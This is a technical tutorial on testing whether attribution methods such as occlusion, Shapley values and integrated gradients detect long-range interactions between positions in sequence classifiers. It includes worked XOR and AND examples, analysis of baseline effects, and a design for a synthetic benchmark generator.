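# Testing whether attribution methods recover long-range interactions in sequence classifiers

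## What the question asks: scores for positions and scores for pairs

A sequence classifier is a model that takes an ordered input and returns one label. It might label a film review by its sentiment, a stretch of DNA by whether a certain protein binds to it, or a time series such as a heart recording. Most of these models are neural networks with too many weights for anyone to find the reason for a label by reading them. Researchers therefore use post-hoc attribution methods, which score the parts of one input by their contribution to one prediction of a trained model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the result as a list of numbers, one for each input feature, for one chosen output of the network. For a sequence, these are per-position scores, which software usually shows as a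 heatmap over the words or bases.

However, labels often depend on combinations. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) ran two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pre-trained transformer, DistilBERT, predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch predicted a negative one with 97.6% confidence. In the transformer, "not" and "bad" had a positive effect in combination, although "bad" is negative by itself. In the convolutional network, word combinations mostly had negative effects, such as "movie" with "bad". The decisive words in this example are adjacent, but interacting elements can also be far apart, as in the regulation of DNA. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) note that additive attributions cannot capture effects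 such as cooperation between motifs (short patterns that proteins recognise) and the spacing between them.

Saying that an attribution method "found" an interaction between two positions can mean two things that are easily confused. The method may give both positions scores that stand out from the rest of the sequence, or it may show that the effect of one position depends on the other. A heatmap with two bright words supports only the first claim. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) point out in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* that attribution methods in general lump interactions together in their scores, so a reader cannot tell whether a large score comes from the feature alone or from its combination with others.

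### The main methods for scoring positions

Let f(x) be the classifier's score for the class in question on input x. All the methods below need a single number like this. Nagai and colleagues note that for DNA models that predict a whole profile along the sequence, how the analyst reduces the profile to one number can strongly affect the attributions.

The simplest method takes the gradient, the derivative of f with respect to each input value. In text, each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of numbers, so the analyst has to reduce a vector of derivatives to one score. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses the vector's length, which loses the sign. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by its input value and, for an embedding, sums the products. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between gradient and gradient times input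 with a linear model in which capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an investor should put the next dollar into the second investment. If the investments were $100,000 and $1,000, gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, the amounts they contributed to the final capital.

A derivative at one point can be misleading where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the input has plainly changed the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline b to the input x and multiplies by the distance travelled:

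score of i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. A sum over 20 to 300 points on the line usually comes within 5% of the integral.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation for images. The method passes the output score backwards through the network. The most common rule divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their weighted activations. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the method to text classifiers and states its conservation principle, that the shares in every layer sum to the output score. Ancona and colleagues prove that the common rule is equivalent to gradient times input when all activations are rectified linear units, which output max(0,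 z). Agreement between the two methods on such a network therefore doesn't independently confirm either one.

Occlusion uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It replaces one position, runs the classifier again and records the drop in the output, f(x) − f(x without i). LIME deletes many parts of the input at a time, chosen at random. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) represent a text by the presence or absence of each word, run the classifier on copies with words removed, and fit a linear regression to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. They use the regression coefficients as the scores. They warn that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the model is highly non-linear even near the input.

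Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Starting with all positions absent, the method adds them one by one in some order and credits each with the resulting change in output. A position's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The number of orders grows factorially with input length, so software approximates the average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of such approximations.

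*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients all produce the exact Shapley values on a linear model if the baseline is zero. The methods disagree considerably on real networks. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Interactions are one source of this disagreement, and two positions are enough to show how.

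### Interaction, baseline and distance

The interaction of two positions is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not add up to:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, use the same expression and point out that it is zero when the two positions do not interact, because adding the second then has the same effect whether or not the first is present. A pair score is a number of this kind, computed for each pair of positions. The interaction differs from the joint effect, f(both) − f(neither), which can be large even when the two positions do not interact. The interaction also depends on the rest of the sequence, since a third position may determine whether the combination has an effect. From here on, the rest stays as it is in the input, though methods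 such as the Shapley interaction index, the Shapley-Taylor index and Integrated Hessians treat it in other ways.

A neural network has no setting for an absent word, so computing a score for "first only" requires a stand-in for the missing word, called the baseline. It may be a zero vector in place of the embedding, a special mask token, or a value sampled from data. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector for text. They concede that it corresponds to no valid input, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, which makes zero the natural embedding for a word of no importance. Jumelet and Zuidema worry that a fixed baseline can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, on which the model may behave erratically. The choice of baseline is separate from the choice of method. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional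 Decomposition* (2024) shows that an analyst can create a new version of occlusion by keeping its formula and changing the removal rule from a fixed value to an average over sampled ones.

The distance between two positions is the difference between their indices, so neighbours are at distance 1, and positions 3 and 200 are at distance 197. Distance is counted in the model's input units, which may be words, fragments of words, DNA bases or time steps.

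Locality bias occurs when scores favour positions near each other, or near the point where the model's answer is read out, more than the model's behaviour warrants. However, a classifier may itself rely more on nearby words, and scores that reflect this are correct. Position bias is a related tendency to favour certain places in the input, such as the start or the end, regardless of what is there. Finding the causes of either bias requires experiments on particular models and methods.

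### Two positions, worked in full

As an example, a classifier's output f(x, y) might depend on only two positions in the sequence, x and y, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. The input to explain has x = 1 and y = 1, and the baseline for both is 0, so "absent" means 0. Four runs of the classifier give its output for every combination of x and y: f(1,1), f(1,0), f(0,1) and f(0,0).

The first example is AND, which outputs 1 only if both positions hold a 1. Under occlusion, removing x lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x scores 1, and so does y. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which x and y can be added. Adding x first leaves the output at 0, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so x scores 1/2, as does y. The interaction between x and y is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

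OR outputs 1 if at least one position holds a 1. When x and y both hold a 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. In the Shapley calculation, whichever position is added first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each again averages 1/2. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which is negative because the two positions are redundant.

XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of the two positions holds a 1, so for this input the output is 0. Removing either position raises the output to 1, so occlusion scores each position −1. Adding a position first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so each position's Shapley value is 0. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, the largest of the three in absolute value.

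The table adds a fourth rule, the plain average (x + y)/2, in which the two positions do not interact at all.

| Rule | f(1,1) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(0,0) | Occlusion, x and y | Shapley, x and y | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |

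Occlusion misses both positions under OR, and Shapley values miss both under XOR. These results follow from the methods' definitions, not from approximations or programming errors. The signs depend on which class's score is explained. For the label that the XOR classifier predicts here, the score is 1 − f, so occlusion gives +1 for each position and the interaction becomes +2, while the Shapley values remain at 0.

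Every function of two bits can be written as f(x,y) = f(0,0) + ax + by + cxy, where a and b are the separate effects of x and y, and c is their interaction. Occlusion gives x the score a + c and y the score b + c, so both scores include the whole interaction. The Shapley value of x is a + c/2. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that, in general, the Shapley value splits each interaction term equally among the features that take part in it. For XOR, a = b = 1 and c = −2, so each bit's Shapley value is 1 − 1 = 0.

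Gradient-based methods also need f to be defined for inputs between 0 and 1, so the example requires a smooth version of each rule. For XOR the obvious choice is x + y − 2xy, which matches all four outputs. Its derivative with respect to x is 1 − 2y, and its derivative with respect to y is 1 − 2x. At the input, where x = y = 1, both are −1, so gradient times input gives each position a score of −1, the same as occlusion. Integrated gradients averages each derivative along the line x = y = α from α = 0 to 1, where both equal 1 − 2α. The positive values in the first half cancel the negative values in the second, so both scores are 0, the same as the Shapley values.

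That zero does not depend on the particular polynomial. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) notes that, for two features, completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path. For XOR with a zero baseline, both outputs are 0, so the scores must sum to 0. If x and y also play identical roles in the function, integrated gradients give them equal scores, so both scores are 0. A trained network that treats its two inputs slightly differently could produce scores such as 0.1 and −0.1, but not two large positive scores. Janizek and colleagues observed the effect in a neural network that represented XOR. With the zero baseline, integrated gradients gave identical attributions to the input with both features on and the input with both off, and only the pair score differed between them.

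The plain gradient is less predictable. The XOR network of Janizek and colleagues was saturated (flat) at all four inputs. On such a network, the gradient and gradient times input are both close to 0 at the input, whereas both are −1 for the polynomial with the same four outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show that layer-wise relevance propagation can assign different scores even to two networks whose outputs agree on every possible input. The four outputs therefore do not determine its scores, so the table has no column for it. LIME lies between the two columns. Its coefficients equal the Shapley values if its regression weights all four combinations equally, and they approach occlusion as combinations close to the input get more weight.

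### The same rules with a different baseline

The zeros for XOR depend on treating an absent position as 0. If an absent position instead holds a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the analyst averages the output over the possibilities, XOR averages 1/2 when both positions are absent. It also averages 1/2 when only x or only y is present, since the random bit differs from the present one half of the time. When both are present, the output is still 0.

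A position that arrives first therefore earns nothing, and a position that arrives second earns 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. The Shapley values are −1/4 each. The interaction is 0 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = −1/2. The other rules change as well:

| Rule, random-bit baseline | Occlusion, x and y | Shapley, x and y | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 and 1/2 | 3/8 and 3/8 | 1/4 |
| OR | 0 and 0 | 1/8 and 1/8 | −1/4 |
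| XOR | −1/2 and −1/2 | −1/4 and −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Average | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 0 |

With the same classifier and input, the random baseline makes the Shapley values for XOR nonzero. Integrated gradients also become nonzero, giving −1/4 and −1/4 for the polynomial x + y − 2xy when averaged over the four possible baselines. The interaction keeps its sign under every rule but shrinks to a quarter of its former size, because each random bit has an even chance of matching the value it replaces, and the interaction is then zero. Analysts therefore cannot safely compare pair scores from studies with different baselines unless they allow for this factor. Occlusion under OR stays at 0 with either baseline, so a better baseline does not solve the problem of redundancy.

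A fixed baseline has a further weakness when its value is also an ordinary input value. For the inputs x = 1 and y = 0, an XOR classifier outputs 1, and replacing y with a baseline of 0 changes nothing. Occlusion and the Shapley value both give 1 to x and 0 to y, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, although the label depends on both positions. If the replacements are random bits instead, the Shapley values are 1/4 each and the interaction is 1/2. A mask token or a zero embedding also avoids the problem, because no real token has that value, but XOR does not define an output for "1 and mask", so the scores depend on whatever the trained network returns for that input.

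Much of the literature leaves such choices implicit. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a study should state them along with its heatmap. For Shapley values, they distinguish between a single fixed reference, values sampled independently of the positions that remain, and values sampled conditionally on those positions. The last two agree only if the features are independent, as the bits in the example are. In natural text or DNA, they generally differ. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, also stress that the meaning of a Shapley value depends on the game behind it. They simulated data with mutual dependence but no pairwise dependence, as XOR produces when its two inputs are fair coin flips, and reported that SHAP performed favourably on them. Shapley values can therefore detect XOR in some settings.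 On the input (1,1), they fail with the zero baseline but succeed with random bits.

### Why two high scores do not identify a pair

In the first table, AND, OR and the average have the same Shapley values, 1/2 and 1/2, but their interactions are 1, −1 and 0. The method highlights both positions in all three cases, and its scores don't show whether the function requires both positions, requires only one of them, or adds their separate effects. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) states more generally that individual Shapley values cannot be used to assess synergies or redundancies.

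Ancona and colleagues give a formal reason that covers other methods too. They consider the condition that, for every group of n features, the group's scores sum to the change in output when the group is removed. They prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion satisfy this condition for all n only on models that behave linearly. One number per feature leaves "not enough degrees of freedom to capture nonlinear interactions". With two positions, the condition for n = 1 requires each score to equal the occlusion score, and the condition for n = 2 requires the two scores to sum to f(1,1) − f(0,0). The sum of the occlusion scores differs from f(1,1) − f(0,0) by exactly the interaction, so both conditions can hold only if the interaction is zero.

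In the two-position example, combining two methods recovers the interaction. A position's occlusion score minus its Shapley value is c/2, half of the interaction, which neither score gives alone. But in a longer sequence with many pairwise interactions, this difference is half the sum of the position's interactions with all its partners. Positive and negative terms may cancel, and the sum doesn't identify the partners.

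Even exact per-position scores can fail to distinguish local interactions from long-range ones. Suppose positions 3, 4, 200 and 201 all hold a 1 and the baseline is zero. One classifier computes x₃x₄ + x₂₀₀x₂₀₁, which pairs only neighbours. Another computes x₃x₂₀₀ + x₄x₂₀₁, which pairs only positions 197 apart. For both classifiers, occlusion gives each of the four positions a score of 1, while Shapley values and integrated gradients give each a score of 1/2.

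If the analyst already knows that exactly one pair decides the label, two high scores point to that pair, but the scores alone don't show that the two positions interact. The inference fails if another feature contributes independently. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where the three features are independent and have zero means. On the input (1,1,1), all three features receive the same Shapley value, although only X₂ and X₃ interact. Occlusion to the mean gives scores of 1, 2 and 2, but X₁ + 2X₂ + 2X₃, which has no interaction, would give the same scores.

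One case suggests that the difference between scoring positions and scoring combinations matters in practice. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, a version of the trolley problem without the moral dilemma, so that "True" was clearly the right answer. The model answered correctly only 8% of the time. SHAP identified individual occurrences of "trolley" as the main cause of the error, but replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. A method that searches for interactions found a joint effect of two occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is a single prompt, and the paper doesn't report how far apart the four words were or break down results by distance, so the case isn't evidence about long-range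 interactions.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their method does not address interactions between input features. Per-position methods are not designed to identify pairs, so a fair test of one is whether it gives high scores to both interacting positions. Only methods that score pairs can be tested more strictly, on whether they rank the right pair above the others.

### Why a long-distance failure needs a short-distance comparison

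None of the rules in the tables depends on where x and y are, so the scores are the same whether the two positions are neighbours or a thousand tokens apart. A method can therefore miss a pair at any distance. The XOR network of Janizek and colleagues had two features and the example in *Shapley Sets* had three, and neither involved a sequence or a distance.

Suppose someone trains a classifier on XOR, places the two decisive positions 500 tokens apart, computes Shapley values on the input (1,1) with a zero baseline, and obtains 0 for both positions. The values would also be 0 if the positions were adjacent, so they are not evidence that the method fails at long range. To measure the effect of distance, the experimenter has to run the test with the positions close together and again with them far apart, keeping the rule, input values and baseline the same, and compare the results.

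The classifier must also behave the same way in both conditions. Suppose an AND classifier outputs 1 when the positions are close and 0.6 when they are far apart, with 0 for the other three combinations. Each position's Shapley value then falls from 0.5 to 0.3 because the model is less sensitive to the distant pair, not because the attribution method has a locality bias. A change in scores with distance may indicate such a bias only if the outputs stay the same. Exact occlusion scores and exact Shapley values cannot change in that case, because they depend only on the outputs for the original and altered inputs. Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation also depend on the network's internals, and sampled approximations depend on which alterations the software samples, so testing these methods for locality bias requires measuring their scores at several distances.

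## Building a task whose label depends on two distant positions

Comparing near and distant pairs requires sequences whose decisive positions are known in advance, which in practice means generating them. The experimenter first chooses the rule that assigns a label based on two positions. This choice matters because some rules don't require the classifier to combine the positions.

### Rules for the label

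An XOR label records whether two bits differ. If the bits are independent fair coin flips, knowing one of them leaves the odds of either label at 50:50, so only the two bits together can justify the label. The classifier also needs a way to locate the bits. Putting them at fixed positions would work but would also fix the distance between them, so a test that varies distance has to mark the bits another way, such as by giving them their own tokens.

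An equality task extends XOR to larger alphabets. Jumelet and Zuidema trained networks to accept strings whose first two symbols are identical, such as aabcb, and to reject copies with one of those two symbols changed, such as cabcb. If the replacements are evenly spread, one symbol alone gives no information about the label. The two positions are always adjacent in this task, but their palindrome task reaches greater distances. It uses strings of up to 18 symbols in which each symbol in the first half must match its mirror image in the second. In a string of 18, the first symbol's partner is 17 positions away and the ninth symbol's partner is adjacent. They report only an average over all pairs, not results by distance.

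If a label depends on the order of two tokens, the presence of one token doesn't predict the label, but its position does. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used such a rule in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserting two invented tokens into film reviews and online comments. If both tokens land at random among 200 positions, a token at position 20 comes first with probability 180/199, or 90%. When the tokens are at least 100 positions apart, the earlier one is always in the first half, so a classifier can infer the order from one token and its position. Bastings and colleagues kept the tokens at most 50 positions apart, and their metrics average over all test examples regardless of distance. In another of their rules, one of two tokens indicates the label, but only if a third token is also present. The third token alone gives no information about the label, but the indicator does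 because it always matches the label when the third token is present.

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) labels a string over a, b, c and d positive if it contains the symbols of ab, bc, cd or dc in order, with any number of symbols in between. Several pairs can justify the same label. For example, aacb contains ab twice, at distances 3 and 2, so removing either a leaves the other. This is the same redundancy that gave occlusion scores of 0 under OR. Single symbols also carry some information, since a two-symbol string ending in a cannot be positive. At length 200, practically every random string is positive, because any string with both a c and a d is, so the experimenter has to construct the negatives deliberately.

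In a well-nested string of brackets, each bracket has one partner. Jumelet and Zuidema trained networks to recognise such strings, using up to 20 round and square brackets, and made negative examples by changing one bracket to any other. Some of these negatives can be identified without comparing a pair, because a string that starts with a closing bracket is wrong whatever follows. Changing only the type of a bracket, from round to square or back, would avoid this and leave exactly one mismatched pair. In Hao's version, the task is to predict the next valid closing bracket. The answer depends on the last unclosed bracket, but identifying that bracket requires reading the ones after it.

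In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) adapted the adding problem, a standard memory test for recurrent networks. Each position holds a number in one of two channels. Only two positions use the first channel, and the network has to output the sum of their numbers or, in another version, the first minus the second. The original problem used markers to identify the two numbers, but Arras and colleagues dropped them because it is unclear what attribution score a marker should receive. Their test sequences had 13 or 14 positions, so the two numbers were at most 13 positions apart.

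Each number alone predicts part of the output, and addition, like the plain average, involves no interaction. For subtraction, the interaction depends on how the network handles a missing first number. The interaction is 0 if the network returns −n₂, and −2n₂ if it treats the second number as the first and returns n₂. Arithmetic tasks are therefore better for testing per-position scores than pair scores.

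| Rule | Does one position alone predict the label? | Can several pairs justify the label? |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two fair bits | No | No |
| Equality of two symbols | No, if both classes use the symbols equally often | No; in palindromes, all pairs must match |
| Order of two tokens | Not by its presence, but increasingly by its place | No |
| Non-contiguous subsequence | Partly | Yes |
| Matching brackets | Sometimes, depending on how the negatives are made | All pairs must match |
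| Subtraction of two marked numbers | Partly | No |

Of the rules considered here, only XOR and equality of two symbols require exactly two positions, however far apart they are. The rest of the design uses XOR.

### Drawing the distance first

Arras and colleagues drew the two positions at random and let the distance follow. In a sequence of 200 positions there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible pairs, of which 200 − d are at distance d. The probability of distance d is therefore

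2(200 − d) / (200 × 199).

If the two decisive positions are drawn uniformly at random from a sequence of 200, short distances are more common than long ones. Pairs at most 50 apart make up 44% of the data, and pairs at least 150 apart only 6%. Among 10,000 training sequences, about 100 would have the decisive positions next to each other, 25 would have them 150 apart, and 10 would have them 180 apart. A classifier might never learn the distant cases, and an attribution method would then have no interaction to find. Drawing the distance first, with equal probability for every value in the chosen range, and then drawing the pair's location corrects this imbalance.

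Sequence length should stay fixed as distance grows. A longer sequence has more positions that a method could wrongly rank above the decisive ones, so its ranking can get worse even if distance has no effect. Jumelet and Zuidema saw this in natural sentences, where a word's strongest interaction was less often with its grammatical parent as sentences got longer. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) separates the two factors in language models by varying the distance between relevant pieces of text at a fixed input length. Earlier work by Levy and colleagues added irrelevant text and so measured the effect of length.

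### Separating distance from place

Even when every sequence has the same length, the distance between the two decisive positions limits where they can be. In a sequence of 200, two positions that are 180 apart must fall one in the first 20 and one in the last 20. Suppose a method ignores the classifier and scores each position by its closeness to the nearest end. At distance 180, the decisive positions have an average rank of 20.5 out of 200. For adjacent positions placed at random, the average rank is 101, about the same as chance. This useless method would therefore seem to work well at long range and fail at short range. A method that scores middle positions highest would show the reverse pattern, which an experimenter could mistake for a locality bias.

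The most thorough remedy is to make the sequence at least twice as long as the greatest distance, so that every position can hold a decisive token at every distance. A sequence of 200 positions allows this up to distance 100, while distance 180 would require 360 positions. If the sequence cannot be lengthened, the experimenter should at least use every placement that each distance allows, because a single placement per distance would confound distance with position. A second test set can then put near pairs where the distant ones have to be, with both positions inside the first 20 or both inside the last 20. A method that merely favours the ends benefits equally on both sets.

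A single-position control helps test whether a method gives a token a low score because its partner is far away. The experimenter keeps the sequences, changes the labels so that they depend on only one of the two decisive tokens, and trains another classifier on them. If the method also gives a token at position 100 a low score in this task, the low score in the pair task may be unrelated to the partner's distance. The comparison is imperfect because the control classifier is a different network and may itself handle some positions better than others.

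### Decoys

If the two bits are the only unusual tokens among 200 ordinary ones, a method can find both just by giving high scores to rare tokens. Bastings and colleagues use invented tokens that never occur in the original texts, so their task has this weakness. They inserted single rule tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier would not treat every text containing one as abnormal. But in the texts that follow the rule, the rule tokens are still the only invented ones.

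Decoys, which are tokens of the same kind as the decisive ones but have no bearing on the label, remove this advantage. For example, every sequence might contain ten lettered tokens, A to J, each carrying a bit, while the label depends only on the bits of A and B. The classifier can learn which letters matter, but a method that highlights lettered tokens indiscriminately has only a 1 in 45 chance of ranking A and B as the top two.

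Good decoys also match the decisive tokens in position and distance. If A and B are 180 positions apart while the decoys are scattered over the whole sequence, an attribution method can still identify A and B by their closeness to the ends. One solution is to place two decoys, C and D, by the same procedure as A and B and at the same distance from each other. A method biased towards certain positions or distances then favours both pairs equally. A trained classifier may still respond slightly to a decoy, which makes a small score for that decoy correct. The experimenter therefore has to measure the classifier's response before counting such a score as an error.

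### Local signals beside the distant pair

A task with long inputs does not necessarily require long-range interactions. In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) studied the Long Range Arena, a widely used set of classification tasks with 1,000 to 16,000 input elements. They trained convolutional networks on these tasks, using small filters to limit how far information could travel. On film reviews of at least 1,000 bytes, a network that could combine only bytes at most eight positions away reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for MEGA, the best model at the time. The convolutional networks did much worse on Pathfinder, where the model must decide whether a dashed line connects two points in an image. Filters of up to 31 positions gave 51% to 52% accuracy, and the largest filter, of 61 positions, reached 72%,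 compared with MEGA's 96%.

Synthetic tasks often have the opposite fault. In *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025) argue that most synthetic long-range tasks for graph networks, which mostly pass information from each node to its neighbours, depend only on distant interactions. A simple rewiring that links the distant nodes therefore turns them into short-range tasks. Real graph data are mostly local, and a good solution should usually prioritise nearby interactions while also capturing distant ones.

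The same argument applies to sequences. If every decisive pair is exactly 150 positions apart, a network with connections that skip 150 positions can process the pair as if they were neighbours. Drawing the distances from a wide range prevents this, but the label still doesn't depend on any local effects. A method with a locality bias might then give the distant pair its highest scores only because nothing else affects the label. Real text and DNA also contain local effects, which such a method might score above the distant pair.

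Bamberger and colleagues also propose a way to measure range. For a task with one output y for the whole graph, the range at node u is the average distance to the other nodes, weighted by how strongly each one affects the output jointly with u:

range(u) = Σᵥ |∂²y/∂xᵤ∂xᵥ| × distance(u, v) / Σᵥ |∂²y/∂xᵤ∂xᵥ|

In tests on tasks of known range, the measured range approached the true one as networks got deeper and solved the task better. A version of the measure that uses first derivatives and needs less computation was then applied to two popular peptide benchmarks. Networks with a range of about one step did best and those with longer ranges did worst, which suggests that the tasks are more local than researchers had assumed.

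The measure applies to sequences if distance is the difference between indices, but averaging it over positions can hide a mix of short and long interactions. If y = x₁₀x₁₆₀ + x₈₀x₈₁, for example, the range is 150 at positions 10 and 160 and 1 at positions 80 and 81. The average is 75.5, although no pair is that far apart. The second derivative is also one of the pair scores researchers want to test, so it cannot serve as independent ground truth for them. Neither problem arises with generated data, because the experimenter knows the distances.

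One useful way to construct tasks is to multiply an interaction function, which determines how two nodes combine, by a distance function, which determines how much each distance counts. The same interaction can then act at exactly k steps, equally at all distances up to k, or with a strength that decays with distance.

The simplest way to combine near and distant effects in a sequence is to add an adjacent pair, E and F, with its own XOR. The label can be the number of pairs whose bits differ (0, 1 or 2). Because the two contributions are added, A and B interact with each other but not with E or F. If the label were positive only when the bits differed in both pairs, all four bits would interact and the ground truth would contain six interacting pairs instead of two. The data of Bastings and colleagues also combine a rule with ordinary text, but the rule alone sets the label wherever it applies,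 so the text and the pair never jointly determine a label.

### Features that help without predicting the label

A suppressor variable is a feature that has no association with the label but still helps a classifier predict it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two measurements, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal of interest and d is noise. The formula x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly and gives both measurements weights of equal size, although x₂ contains only noise.

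*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) includes an XOR task in which the label depends on two distant figures. Each 64 × 64 pixel image contains a T-shaped figure near the top left and an L-shaped figure near the bottom right, each either brighter or darker than the background. The label is 0 if both figures are brighter or both are darker, and 1 if one is brighter and the other darker. The four combinations are equally frequent, so neither figure alone predicts the label. The ground truth for attributions is the set of pixels in the two figures.

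The background is random noise, either independent from pixel to pixel or smoothed so that nearby pixels resemble each other. With smoothed noise, background pixels carry information about the noise inside a figure, which a classifier can use to reduce that noise. Clark and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods on a fully connected and a convolutional network, both of which solved the XOR task almost perfectly. Across their tasks, attribution scores mostly matched the ground truth less well with smoothed noise. On the XOR images with smoothed noise, an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the classifier outperformed nearly all the methods. The figures never move in this task, so the results don't show how distance affects the scores.

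Whether a high score for a suppressor is an error depends on what the user wants to know. Clark and colleagues call a feature important only if it is associated with the label, statistically or by construction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods which credit suppressors cannot answer questions about causes of the outcome, since they don't separate suppressors from features associated with the outcome. But a user who asks what the classifier relied on gets a correct answer, because changing the suppressor changes the output. Post-hoc attribution is supposed to show what the classifier relied on, so a test of it should not automatically count high scores for suppressors as errors. Clark and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that a classifier may use only some of the pixels in the ground truth and still be right.

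An XOR-like example from Gjølbye and colleagues also works for a time series. Three positions hold x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent and symmetric around zero. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, and the best classifier computes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The derivatives of this product with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. If s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the derivatives are −1, 1 and 2, so the suppressor x₃ has the largest gradient. In their simulation, LIME, a version of SHAP and the gradient all gave x₃ substantial importance.

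Pair scores have the same difficulty. The product expands to x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ − x₃², so the classifier combines x₁ with x₃ as strongly as it combines x₁ with x₂. Yet x₁ and x₃ together reveal only s₁, which alone is unrelated to the label. A pair-scoring method that reports x₁ and x₃ describes the classifier correctly, but it would score lower if the ground truth listed only x₁ and x₂. The main test should therefore avoid suppressors by drawing all token values independently, and a separate condition can introduce one deliberately.

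### A complete generator

The vocabulary has 400 tokens: 380 fillers and 20 lettered tokens, A0, A1, B0, B1 and so on up to J0 and J1. The experimenter generates each sequence of 200 positions as follows:

1. Draw a distance d from 1 to 180, all values being equally likely.
2. Draw a start i from 1 to 200 − d. Place letters A and B at i and i + d, with a coin flip to decide which comes first. Place C and D in the same way, with the same d and a new start.
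3. Place E and F next to each other, with a start drawn from 1 to 199 and a coin flip for their order. Do the same for the decoys G and H. Place the decoys I and J at two random positions.
4. If two letters share a position, keep d and repeat steps 2 and 3. Drawing d again would make some distances rarer than others.
5. Flip a fair coin for the bit of each of the ten letters.
6. Fill the other 190 positions with filler tokens, each drawn independently with equal probability.
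7. Set the label to the number of pairs, among A–B and E–F, whose bits differ.

On average, each of the 400 tokens occurs 0.5 times per sequence, so rarity doesn't distinguish letters from fillers. A training set of 180,000 sequences contains about 1,000 for each distance. If the pairs of positions were chosen at random, only about 180 sequences would have distance 180. For testing, the experimenter generates 1,000 new sequences at each of the distances 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 150 and 180. In two further sets of 1,000, at distances 1 and 10, A–B and C–D each lie entirely within the first 20 or the last 20 positions. These sizes are starting values, and a classifier that learns the task poorly may need more data.

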